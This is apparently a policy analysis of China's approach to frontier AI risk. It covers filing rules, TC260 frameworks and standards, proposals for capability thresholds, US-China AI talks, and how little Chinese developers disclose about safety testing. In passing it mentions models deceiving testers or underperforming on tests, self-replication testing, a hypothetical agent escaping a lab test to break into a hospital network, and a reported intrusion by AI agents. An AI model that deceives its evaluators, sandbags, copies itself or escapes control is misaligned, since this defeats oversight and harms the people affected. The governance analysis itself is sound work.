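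**In California**, publishing a model's weights counts as deployment, because the law's definition includes making a model available for copying and modification. The developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the time of the release, though it may leave out details that would help attackers. It must also follow its own safety framework. If that framework rules out open release for a model with this skill, publishing the weights could cost the developer up to $1 million per violation, or 0.05% of its revenue.

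If the policy states only that the company "may consider" keeping such a model closed, the release is probably lawful. The developer could also argue that the test did not reveal a catastrophic risk as California defines it, because breaking into one company would cause far less than $1 billion in damage. That argument would be weak if the same model could attack thousands of companies at once. But the developer makes the first assessment, and SB 53 gives no state official the power to order it to wait.

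**In China**, the developer may not have to file anything if it only publishes the weights. If it also launches a chatbot based on the model, it must file before the launch, but the security assessment does not require the result of its hacking test. The regulator might well object if it heard about the test. Export controls and the registration of open releases could impose separate obligations.

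If the developer built the same hacking skill into a smaller model, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, it would no longer have to publish a risk assessment for the model in California, because the model would fall below the 10^26-operation threshold. The EU's duties would still apply. Nothing would change in China, because the filing rules there do not depend on training compute.

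## Missing rules or an early stage: two readings of China's approach

Analysts reading the same Chinese documents disagree about what the lack of a rule on capability means. Some conclude that China has no regime for frontier models. Others see regulation at an early stage and expect parts of the framework to become binding. Few people hold either view without qualification. Zhang and colleagues, for example, make the most detailed case that important rules are missing, but they also think Chinese institutions could adopt those rules fairly easily.

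### The case that the rules are missing

The argument begins with competition. Suppose a Chinese developer finds that its new model is alarmingly good at hacking, and its engineers want three more months to work on safeguards. The framework advises caution, but a rival can release a similar model next week and take the customers. The rival faces no penalty for ignoring the framework, so only the careful company loses business. Zhang and colleagues point to the same problem in the United States, where Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

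Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 Chinese large language models, though very few of them can be near the frontier. Thorbecke wants the United States and China to slow the race and open direct channels for companies and researchers to share safety information. Beijing shows little sign of agreeing to slow down on American terms. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia, who called AI a "core sovereignty capability" and said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US firms. Su's remarks don't rule out Beijing rejecting such a pause but still restraining its own companies.

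Critics also argue that filing rewards the wrong kind of work. The time a safety team spends on the required question banks helps get the model onto the market, while testing whether the model can design a pathogen does not help and might produce unwelcome results. Scholars cited by Zhang and colleagues support the premise. Zou and colleagues, writing in the *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*, find that China's AI regulations share an emphasis on content safety over other kinds of risk. A 2024 Asia Society analysis puts control of information at the top of the government's unstated ranking of AI risks. However, these studies describe the rules, not how companies divide their time.

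New official projects do not necessarily change the emphasis. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities have started building a safety benchmark for AI models. Chen names data leaks and hallucinations as the concerns.

The argument's last claim is that nobody has to test for catastrophic capabilities or report them. Some support for this comes from inside the state system. Hu Naying is a deputy director of safety governance at the AI institute of CAICT, the state-affiliated research body that tested code-writing models in 2025. In *AI越界警示*, a commentary for Xinhua, Hu (2026) credits China with a foundation of assessments, standards and industry practice, but says that methods for evaluating high-risk autonomous abilities, testing during development and monitoring after deployment still need work.

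Hu recommends managing models according to their capability and potential harm, and strengthening independent tests of highly autonomous models before release. Developers would reassess a model after a major update or after giving it new tools or wider permissions. Hu also wants clear responsibility for high-risk training and testing. To keep safety requirements from staying "on paper", Hu proposes putting risk-management standards and industry commitments into practice through a cycle of testing, correction and retesting. Hu, a specialist at a state institute, would have little need to recommend independent tests before release if existing rules already ensured them, though Hu does not claim that China has no frontier regime.

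### A proposal based on emergency preparedness

In September 2024, an international group of experts including Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan called on governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". Xue chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, so the idea had a supporter close to the government. Zhang and colleagues developed it into a specific proposal for China, which they first circulated in November 2025 and updated for a conference in June 2026. Four of the six authors work at Chinese universities.

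They first observe that China's leaders already treat AI as a possible source of emergencies. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. TC260 issued guidelines in September 2025 on emergencies in generative AI services, which sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels.

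Zhang and colleagues think China's approach is weak in what happens before an emergency. Chinese rules on assessment and incident reporting do not require developers to look for dangerous capabilities during research, or to decide in advance what to do if they find any. Zhang and colleagues compare their proposed measures to fire-resistant building codes, which stop fires from starting, rather than to fire escapes.

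They also infer from a list in the emergency plan that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. That may be reading too much into it. The list also includes network data security, and a large leak of personal data from a chatbot could count as an AI security incident.

Their remedy is to require a frontier safety policy, their term for a company safety framework, as a condition of filing. Companies that file already have to keep certain documents and pass a security assessment. The documents would include the policy, and the assessment would include tests for catastrophic risk. These could be the tests that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, published in July 2025. The policy would have to name several capability thresholds above the current model's level and the safeguards for each. The authors leave open whether developers or regulators should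 set the thresholds.

For example, a company might file a chatbot that can find known flaws in old software but cannot break into a network. Its policy could set the next threshold at breaking into a small test network without help, with a promise to keep the weights private and monitor users for suspicious requests if a model reaches it. If the company's new model passed that test a year later, the company would already know what it had to do, and the CAC could compare the company's actions with its promise. If the company launched the chatbot without the safeguards, the CAC would have a specific reason to refuse the filing.

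A filing condition applies only to companies that have to file. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest a second route, in which China's future AI law would require frontier developers to adopt these policies directly. They point to a model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that would require AI providers to assess risks before and during deployment and to manage them through systems set up in advance. A law written for developers could also cover a company that publishes model weights without running a service.

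The authors think the proposal suits China because officials already use a similar structure for other disasters. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. Setting thresholds and planning safeguards belong in the first phase, and repeated testing in the second. The paper's definition of an AI catastrophe, at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, is also consistent with the most severe tier in China's natural disaster plan.

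This is an advantage, because ministries would be extending a system they know instead of importing a foreign one. But the paper's comparison between capability tests and earthquake monitoring has limits. A developer that tests its own model has a commercial reason to prefer a low score, whereas the people who run earthquake sensors don't lose money when they detect an earthquake. The model itself may also underperform on the test, a problem that earthquake monitoring does not have. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that self-assessment can lead to underreporting and that thresholds are less useful against dangers that nobody has thought to measure.

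### The case that regulation is at an early stage

Sheehan and Singer, both at the Carnegie Endowment, treat version 2.0 of the framework as a possible preview of technical standards, "and possibly regulations". They conclude that it may serve as a foundation for later policy, partly because of who wrote it. The CAC guided the project, and the acknowledgements list the most influential technical organisations close to the government, along with leading laboratories, universities and companies. The CAC was also involved in version 3.0, which its data and technology centre helped to draft, according to National Business Daily's *全国网络安全标准化技术委员会发布《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》* (2026).

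An agency that helps write a list of risks is probably more likely to regulate them than one that only receives the list. But the framework's list is long, and the agency may not regulate every risk on it.

Sheehan and Singer's other main evidence is how quickly TC260 follows up. Four months after releasing version 1.0, it published a draft plan of the standards needed to put the framework into practice. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks. They also note that version 2.0 pairs risks with technical countermeasures. For loss of control, these include "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A standards committee could write a requirement more easily from a countermeasure like that than from a general warning.

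Their conclusions are cautious. They expect control of political content to remain the priority, and they call the countermeasure for open models "unsatisfying" because it amounts to assessing more carefully how security flaws spread. They judge that China lags behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks and that it currently gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". They forecast that standards will come quickly and that binding regulation is possible.

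Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, is more confident. Carr objects to proposals, such as the one from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, under which democracies must build a system first and China is treated as the last and most difficult participant. In Carr's account, China already has an extensive system of rules, assessment, filing, standards and oversight, built in stages alongside the technology since its 2022 rules on algorithms. Carr's point about stages is fair, but a long list of rules shows only that a government can regulate AI, not that it has regulated the capabilities of frontier models.

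Chinese scholars describe a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Zeng, Liang and Zhang that traces a shift in Chinese AI governance from "soft law first" to a combination of soft and hard law. Geopolitechs likens version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual, and sees version 1.0 as valuable mainly as preparation for more detailed rules. It also observes that the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding law since its rules on generative AI, and instead keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. This is consistent with either view, since the CAC might be preparing for regulation or might have found a convenient substitute for it.

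### How earlier guidance gained force

The security requirements for generative AI are a good test of the claim that Chinese guidance tends to harden. TC260 published them as a technical document in February 2024. The national standard based on them, GB/T 45654-2025, was published in April 2025 and took effect that November, about 20 months after the technical document. That is quick for a text with so many exact pass marks.

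But the measures of July 2023 already made a security assessment mandatory, so this is a case of experts who added detail to an existing obligation rather than of an expert warning leading to a new one. The standard is also still formally voluntary.

Labelling of AI-generated content went further. Sheehan and Singer use it as their example of how the framework leads to standards. TC260's draft plan of January 2025 set out the standards needed to implement version 1.0, and some of those on labelling, including a mandatory one, had taken effect by that autumn. The drafters could build on earlier law here too, because the 2023 measures already required labels on images and video.

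The table sets these two cases beside loss of control.

| | Chatbot training data and answers | Labels on AI-made content | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier binding duty | Security assessment, under the 2023 measures | Labels on images and video, under the 2023 measures | None specific to it |
| Guidance | TC260 technical document, February 2024 | Framework 1.0, September 2024, and draft standards plan, January 2025 | Framework, September 2024 onwards; joint guidelines on agents, May 2026 |
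| Standard | Recommended national standard, in force November 2025 | Mandatory national standard, in force September 2025 | Recommended industry standard that includes controllability, in force November 2026 |
| Effect on a company | Hard to file without meeting it | Must label its content | Expected to manage the risk, but has no capability threshold to meet |

Content can also be lost when a document becomes a standard, as when the 2025 standard dropped the 2024 document's warnings about weapons and AI that copies itself. Zhang and colleagues treat the earlier text as a precedent that TC260 could build on in a new standard. That is possible, but the only warnings about catastrophic risk to enter this process so far were the ones the 2025 standard dropped.

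### Whether loss of control is following the same route

China's treatment of loss of control now goes somewhat beyond the framework. Joint guidelines on agents from May 2026 name "operational loss of control" as a risk, and The Straits Times describes the guidelines as a step from general principles towards more specific rules. The risk they name is more than a scenario about the distant future, although the document is still guidance.

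The next step was an industry standard on managing the risks of AI systems, YD/T 7173-2026. Yicai's *推动AI强化安全治理能力* (2026) reports that CAICT wrote it with 22 universities, research institutes and companies. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) approved it in July 2026, and it took effect on November 1. Companies that follow it rate each identified risk severe, high, medium or low. Their systems should be able to control risk in eight respects, including reliability, security and controllability. Independent auditors should be able to verify how a system works and what it produces.

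This brings controllability into a standard about two years after version 1.0 of the framework, but the details are much less reassuring for anyone worried about catastrophe. In the examples Yicai gives, a severe risk is one that shuts down an organisation's key business, leaks its critical data, badly damages its property or ruins its reputation. An agent that deleted a bank's records would qualify. A model that could help start an epidemic presumably would too, but the scale would put it in the same grade as a business failure. The standard is also voluntary, as the "T" in its number indicates, because Chinese law makes all industry standards voluntary.

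According to Sina's *六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026), TC260's working group on AI safety met at the Shanghai AI Laboratory on July 18, 2026, shortly before it was due to release standards in six fields for public comment. The group discussed key national standards and rules for the safe use of AI in several industries. The venue is interesting because the laboratory has published tests for catastrophic risks. But a standard on the safe use of AI in an industry is unlikely to determine whether a developer may release a powerful general-purpose model.

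AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated summary of news reports, describes plans for safety standards covering a system's whole life, with regular reviews to replace outdated provisions. Standards that began at the development stage could apply to models before companies offer them to the public, which the filing rules mostly do not. The summary mentions no draft text or timetable. Caixin reported that the government also plans to speed up a comprehensive AI law, which could change China's approach more than any of these standards.

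So the passage has begun for ordinary loss of control, in which an agent in use exceeds its permissions and someone has to stop it. It has barely begun for catastrophic loss of control, where the concern is what a model could do if its safeguards failed. The risk-grading standard that TC260 began in 2025 would be a good place to look for a change. If it gave a model a higher risk grade because of its hacking or biological skills, regardless of how few people used it or how harmless the setting was, the standards would cover capability in its own right.

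### How each side answers the other

Someone who thinks the rules are missing can reply that both successful precedents concern content, which the CAC already regulated. No comparable duty exists for dangerous capabilities, so a technical standard would have nothing to fill in. A new duty would also need a basis in higher law, and the Cybersecurity Law's general article on AI may not be enough. The speed with which labels became mandatory, within a year, is therefore weak evidence of how soon a limit on models' hacking ability might follow.

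The word "early" also implies a later stage that may never come. Sheehan and Singer themselves think China hopes standards and evaluations will provide guardrails without burdensome new regulation. If that hope guides policy, the process could end with voluntary standards. Delay also matters more for this risk than for most. A labelling rule that arrives 20 months late can still improve the labels on new content, but if a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model during those 20 months, no later rule can recall them.

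There are also good arguments for the early-stage reading. Chinese regulators can act before a framework matures when they consider a problem urgent. They issued the measures on generative AI less than eight months after ChatGPT launched, so the absence of a rule in 2026 is weak evidence that there will be none in 2028. Adding a dangerous-capability test to the existing filing system would also be much easier than building a new system, as the proposal by Zhang and colleagues shows.

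Those who see China's approach as an early stage can also question the contrast between voluntary and binding rules. In version 3.0, TC260 promises governance that "runs alongside" the technology and keeps adjusting. A company that expects next year's standard to resemble this year's guidance has some reason to comply early, especially if the same officials will review its next filing. This is a fair answer to the claim that the framework has no effect on a company racing its competitors. It is less persuasive for capability thresholds, because the framework does not yet contain any that a company could adopt in advance.

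The view that the rules are missing describes the law in late 2026 more accurately. The early-stage view is mainly a forecast, and the precedents make it plausible but don't show that it will hold for catastrophic risk. How much the difference matters depends on three factual questions.

Which reading is right depends partly on what Chinese developers do without being required to. If the leading companies already test for dangerous capabilities and hold models back when the results are bad, a standard could turn their practice into a rule, and the delay would do little harm. If they test only for what filing requires, the argument about incentives becomes much stronger.

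Which reading is right also depends on how dangerous China's strongest models are. Moving gradually from guidance to law is reasonable while models can give an attacker only modest help, but risky if they can already do serious damage and anyone can download them.

The third is whether the authorities can redirect the powers they already have. Filing, suspension orders and export controls were not designed for catastrophic capabilities, but if officials could use them to stop a dangerous release in time, China would have some protection before it adopted a rule on such capabilities.

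## The Chinese government's case for its approach

Chinese officials present their approach as a way to gain the benefits of AI quickly while controlling its dangers. Xi Jinping gave the most authoritative recent version of this case on July 17, 2026, when he opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to the full text published by Xinhua, he asked how people should get along with machines that begin to think, and how to guarantee safety when algorithms take part in decisions. He did not discuss capability thresholds or explain why China has none. Readers have to infer the official argument against a firm limit on capability from what Xi and others say about AI in general.

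### Development and security as equals

Xi said China always gives development and security equal weight. He compared AI to the legendary Chinese horse that covers a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily.

The best argument for this approach is that delay also does harm. One of Xi's examples was Mazu, an AI weather-warning system that China has promised to help 30 countries adopt. If excessive caution delayed such a system by two years, people would die in storms that it could have predicted. Nobody would blame the regulator for those deaths, so regulators tend to give them too little weight.

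Falling behind can also be a security risk. In a September 2026 article, state security minister Chen Yixin treated American models as a threat to China's critical infrastructure. If a foreign model can find weak points in a Chinese power grid, Chinese engineers need a similarly capable model to find and repair them first. A limit that slowed only Chinese developers could therefore leave the country less safe.

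Giving development and safety equal weight doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. A developer whose model is ready but whose safeguards need another three months must either release it now or wait. The framework leans towards development, its "first priority".

Chen's warning is a good reason to improve China's defences, and perhaps to build very capable models for the defenders. But it doesn't justify releasing such models untested, because an attacker can also use a Chinese open-weight model to attack a Chinese power grid.

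### Rules that change with the technology

Near the end of the speech, Xi quoted an old maxim that wise people change with the times and adapt their methods to events. He said that the faster AI advances, the more precisely regulators must judge how strict to be and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control. Two months later, in the fifth principle of version 3.0, TC260 repeated Xi's list of what to build, from laws to emergency response, in the same order.

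Chinese regulators have mostly written rules for one kind of service at a time, such as deepfakes or AI companions, once its problems were visible, though official texts do not go so far as to say that rules should wait for harm. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a similar trend in other countries. It calls this trend "scenario-based governance", meaning that governments regulate AI in the settings where people use it, whereas earlier efforts mainly targeted algorithms and foundation models.

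Officials who have seen a problem can write a rule that fits it, and revising the rule often keeps it up to date.

Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, applies the same reasoning to loss of control. It argues that without a system for reporting incidents, there will be no record of cases from which to work out how the risk develops, and so no way to control it.

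Regulating in response to observed harms works when the harms start small and happen often. Suppose cloned voices lead to 200 frauds a month and regulators take a year to respond. There will be 2,400 frauds before the new rule, but the rule can prevent many of the later ones. Now suppose a model creates a one-in-fifty chance each year that someone will start an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 20,000 deaths a year, yet in 49 years out of 50 regulators have no harm to respond to, and the first clear evidence of the danger may be the epidemic itself.

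Near misses can sometimes give a warning. Governments learned something about autonomous hacking from the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, without a catastrophe. Learning from incidents is therefore a reasonable plan for cyberattacks, at least while the damage stays limited. It is much less reasonable for biological weapons, because the people behind a failed attempt will probably keep it secret.

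The principle of frequent revision also doesn't rule out testing before release. TC260's filing standard already has companies update their test questions every month, and a regulator could update a test of biological or hacking skills in the same way. Xi's remark about prompt measures against loss of control could support such testing, and Yao and colleagues list "front-end governance", or acting earlier in the process, as another trend. The official argument is therefore a good case against fixing a threshold for ten years, but a weak one against having a threshold that changes.

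### The political case for open models

The first of Xi's four proposals in Shanghai was to encourage open source and sharing. Officials and scholars close to them present open-weight models as a public good, above all for poorer countries. Yao and colleagues argue that a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and models, so many developing countries have to buy from others and follow rules they did not write. A country that can download a strong model can adapt it to its own languages and needs.

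Their main example is Malaysia, where the company Skyvast Cloud runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and open models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. A national laboratory there has also adapted models from another Chinese company, Z.ai. Open models let Malaysia keep sensitive data on its own servers, and no foreign company can switch off a model that Malaysia already holds. The worry about losing access is plausible, since Washington forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's top models in June 2026. Malaysia has reduced its dependence on foreign companies, but it still relies on Chinese ones for chips and new models.

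Chinese developers also argue that open models help defenders. Security teams can inspect an open model, modify it and run it inside their own network. The best-known example is Hugging Face's analysis of the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents. According to The Straits Times, Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the forensic work.

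Restrictions meant to stop cyberattacks can hurt the victims more than the attackers. Investigators have to study malicious code and reconstruct an attack step by step, and a model trained to refuse requests about hacking may refuse to help them. Attackers have no rules to follow, so they can switch to another model.

Still, this is one case, reported by a company whose business is distributing open models. It is also better evidence against clumsy refusals than for publishing weights. A vendor of a closed model could give vetted security teams a less restricted version and still cut off a customer who misused it. Publishing the weights gives the same help to everyone, including future intruders, and experts quoted by The Straits Times warn that others can modify and redistribute open models with little oversight.

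The political case makes it harder for Beijing to adopt a capability threshold. If a Chinese rule kept the weights of the most capable models private, China would be withholding from its partners what it has promised to share, and would look more like the American companies it criticises. Officials could reduce this problem by holding back only the few models that cross a dangerous threshold and leaving the rest open, but Xi's speech does not mention such an exception.

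### Human control through international rules

In the part of his Shanghai speech about keeping AI under human control, Xi also called on countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He named no country, but American limits on chip sales to China are the obvious target. He called instead for "true multilateralism", with an important role for the United Nations and a broadly supported global framework.

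In September, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether talks between China and the United States would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated that the UN should be the main channel and called the talks with Washington one important path (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

The Global Times, a Party-run newspaper, has been blunter, describing Anthropic's calls to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic, according to The Straits Times. Chinese readers have some grounds for this suspicion. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, and a slowdown that began while American models were ahead might well keep them ahead. Under its chief executive's plan for democracies to go first, China would also be left to accept or reject terms that others had written.

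American policy strengthens the argument. On November 16, 2026, three days before President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its restrictions again. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) reports that the measures aim to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. It is hard to persuade a government that a pause is for everyone's safety while restricting its access to computing power. A commentary on China Economic Net, a state news site, argues that technology and trade barriers only raise the cost of innovation, and calls on both countries to give up zero-sum thinking.

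But Anthropic could be right about the danger whatever its motives. TC260 itself warns of models that deceive their testers. A Chinese official can distrust the company and still want Chinese developers to check for such deception.

There is also no international rule on capability for China to adopt. The UN has set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Yao and colleagues describe the panel as providing assessments and the dialogue as a place to exchange views and bring national rules closer together. Trump is unlikely to help create an international rule. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he opposed strong regulation of AI and added, "Frankly, I won't allow that." A government that waits for a global agreement before limiting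 its own developers could wait many years.

China wrote its rules on political content, labels and AI companions without waiting for a treaty, and it applies them to foreign services that reach the mainland public. It could set a capability threshold at home in the same way, without accepting any foreign country's leadership. Chinese companies might then lose ground to American ones that faced no such limit. That is a serious objection, but it is about competition, and American companies make it too.

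### The September agreement with the United States

China has begun to discuss AI risks directly with Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States in September. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, which ended on September 25 with decisions to establish a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for the governments to tell each other about incidents.

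*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the separate texts that the two sides published. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises the next exchange "by November". The Chinese text keeps the ordinary term and promises the exchange "in November". According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said the two sides had agreed on the new name. This discrepancy is small, but there was no detailed joint text to settle what either side owed the other.

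The dialogue commits China to talking. It does not oblige any ministry to write a rule or any company to run a test.

The channel could matter more, although much of it is still undecided. Berkowitz found it unclear what kinds of incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

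If an agent escaped from a test at a Chinese laboratory and broke into an American hospital's network, the laboratory might shut it down and prefer to say nothing. Beijing could warn Washington only if it knew, so the channel between the two governments depends on someone at the laboratory telling the authorities quickly. The 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to report illegal use by their customers, but that requirement doesn't cover the escape of a developer's own model.

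Yuyuan Tantian seems to recognise the problem. It wanted the November talks to define "major risk" and decide which model behaviours count as serious loss of control. It also wanted the two governments to agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one of them fails to report. If they agreed on a 48-hour deadline, for example, Chinese ministries would need to set a shorter one for Chinese companies. This is probably the most direct way for the diplomacy to produce a binding duty within China. However, the duty would only be to report incidents, so a developer could still release a dangerous model that had not yet caused one.

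### What happened in November

On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders' next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That would have brought the talks very close to covering dangerous-capability tests, even if neither country had to adopt the other's methods.

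Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on November 19, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month. On November 24, Caixin still described the dialogue as scheduled for November. The two governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, or officials may have met without publicity.

The known results are limited. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed how to define them. Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed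 to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Both accounts come from the American side. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither the guardrails nor the military agreement. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control, much as he had in July. Official summaries leave things out, so the omission does not disprove the agreement, but China has put less on the record than the United States has.

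Little of this affects Chinese developers. The promise about military decisions applies to commanders and weapons, so a company that trains a general-purpose model can comply without changing anything. Because the guardrails are undefined, they cannot require a particular test or delay a particular release.

Writing in Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri called the September agreement a good first step but noted that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system, but thinks an idea that has become American policy is an obstacle. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen support that view. But American reluctance prevents only a joint rule, and Beijing could still impose pre-release duties on its own companies. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

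### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's largest international institutional project is the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. China proposed it in 2025, and Xi announced a year later that it had been established. He described it as a response to the appeals of the Global South and a way to unite countries behind the development and governance of AI. In September 2026, The Straits Times reported that Singapore was considering an invitation to join.

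In the same speech, Xi promised that China would provide 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries. He also promised centres for cooperation on using AI with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. These could be very useful to countries with few AI specialists. The promises commit China to spending money and sharing expertise abroad, but add no limits beyond existing Chinese law on what its developers can train and release.

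Xi wants countries to coordinate their rules and technical standards, and with many members, the organisation would be a natural place to agree on common tests of models' hacking or biological skills. China would find it awkward to ignore tests adopted by an organisation it founded and hosts. But many members will presumably join to get affordable models and help using them, which gives them little reason to ask China to hold back its best models.

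## Do Chinese developers test for dangerous capabilities without being required to?

No binding Chinese rule requires developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, but official guidance encourages it. Version 2.0 of the framework called on developers to test regularly for loss-of-control risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Some developers evidently test voluntarily. DeepSeek has reportedly done so in private, and in August 2026 Z.ai held back a model's weights while it ran more tests. But the developers of the great majority of Chinese models have published nothing about safety testing, so outsiders can't tell whether they did any.

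### What the companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a safety pledge organised by China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a state-backed body. Zhang and colleagues report that the companies promised to "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public". The companies also promised to fix vulnerabilities promptly and to keep testing each model throughout its life, including by red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

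A company could keep the first promise by completing the security assessment required for filing. Red teaming could go further, but the quoted promise doesn't specify what the attackers should look for. A team could red team a chatbot by trying to get it to insult national heroes, without testing whether it can break into a network.

The companies' promises became a little more specific in July 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association convened a session at the World AI Conference to update them. Five companies that had not signed in December joined. The new text calls for stronger assessment of "risks related to the abuse of AI systems in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse, but "frontier fields" could mean biotechnology or just any new technology.

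Neither passage names a specific test, a capability threshold or a date for publishing results. Zhang and colleagues also do not mention anyone who checks whether the companies keep their commitments. Without such a check, a company's signature does not show how thoroughly it tests, or whether it tests at all.

Outsiders did check a different pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. Z.ai told investors that it was the only Chinese company to sign them. By the deadline in February 2025, it had provided no evidence of acting on any of their five main areas, according to an accountability tracker cited by the newsletter Inferential Gap in *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (2026). Z.ai may have done some of the work without publishing it, but that would defeat much of the purpose of a public commitment.

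### The Shanghai laboratory's red lines

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a much more precise document, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It is separate from TC260's framework and has no official status. The two organizations offered it as an example for developers of general-purpose models to adopt.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the document uses two lines to sort risk into three tiers. The yellow line is an early warning, and as a model approaches it, the developer should add protections and oversight before going further. The red line marks unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to restrictions on developing the model further or releasing it. The document sets detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

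One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The document prescribes tests such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two sets of biology questions, to measure how close a model is to that line. Developers are also supposed to predict a model's abilities before they build it, using scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. They are then supposed to test the model before release and monitor it afterwards.

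The filing rules lack this kind of capability threshold. Predicting a dangerous skill before training also gives a developer time to plan safeguards, whereas a developer that discovers the skill a week before launch has a strong incentive to explain the result away.

However, a model that does very well on the written questions in biology tests may still be of little use to someone who can't keep cell cultures alive. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind has acknowledged that text-based tests measure hands-on laboratory skill poorly, and it used preliminary results from a laboratory trial to help fill the gap. A high score is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't establish that the model has crossed a red line.

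The document's influence on companies is harder to see. By June 2026, almost a year after its publication, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had still not published their own safety frameworks. The laboratory's own tests show that Chinese researchers know how to test models for catastrophic risks, but an outside laboratory's tests are not evidence that a model's developer ran such tests before releasing it.

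### DeepSeek's unpublished tests

DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for frontier risks, including the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but did not publish the tests. Zhang and colleagues mention this in one sentence, citing an earlier report.

If the report is accurate, it is the best available reason not to assume that a company that says nothing about testing hasn't done any. The filing standard doesn't cover self-replication, so DeepSeek would have had no regulatory reason to examine it and presumably did so because someone at the company thought the result was worth knowing.

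But the tests can't reassure anyone outside DeepSeek, because the public doesn't know how hard they were, how the models scored or whether a bad score would have delayed a release. A developer could truthfully claim to have tested for self-replication after asking a model once to copy itself to another server and recording its refusal as a pass. A more careful developer would remove the refusals, give the model suitable tools and try many times.

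The Future of Life Institute found no mention of tests for biological, chemical or cyber risks in DeepSeek's more recent disclosures about its V4 model.

### What SemiAnalysis counted

The broadest evidence on disclosure comes from a review by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. It covered 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures, citing Reuters.

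SemiAnalysis found published safety evaluation results that it could match to a specific model for 31 of 857 releases, or 3.6%. Only nine releases, about 1% of the total, had these results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. The other 13 presumably had some safety information but no result that clearly belonged to one model.

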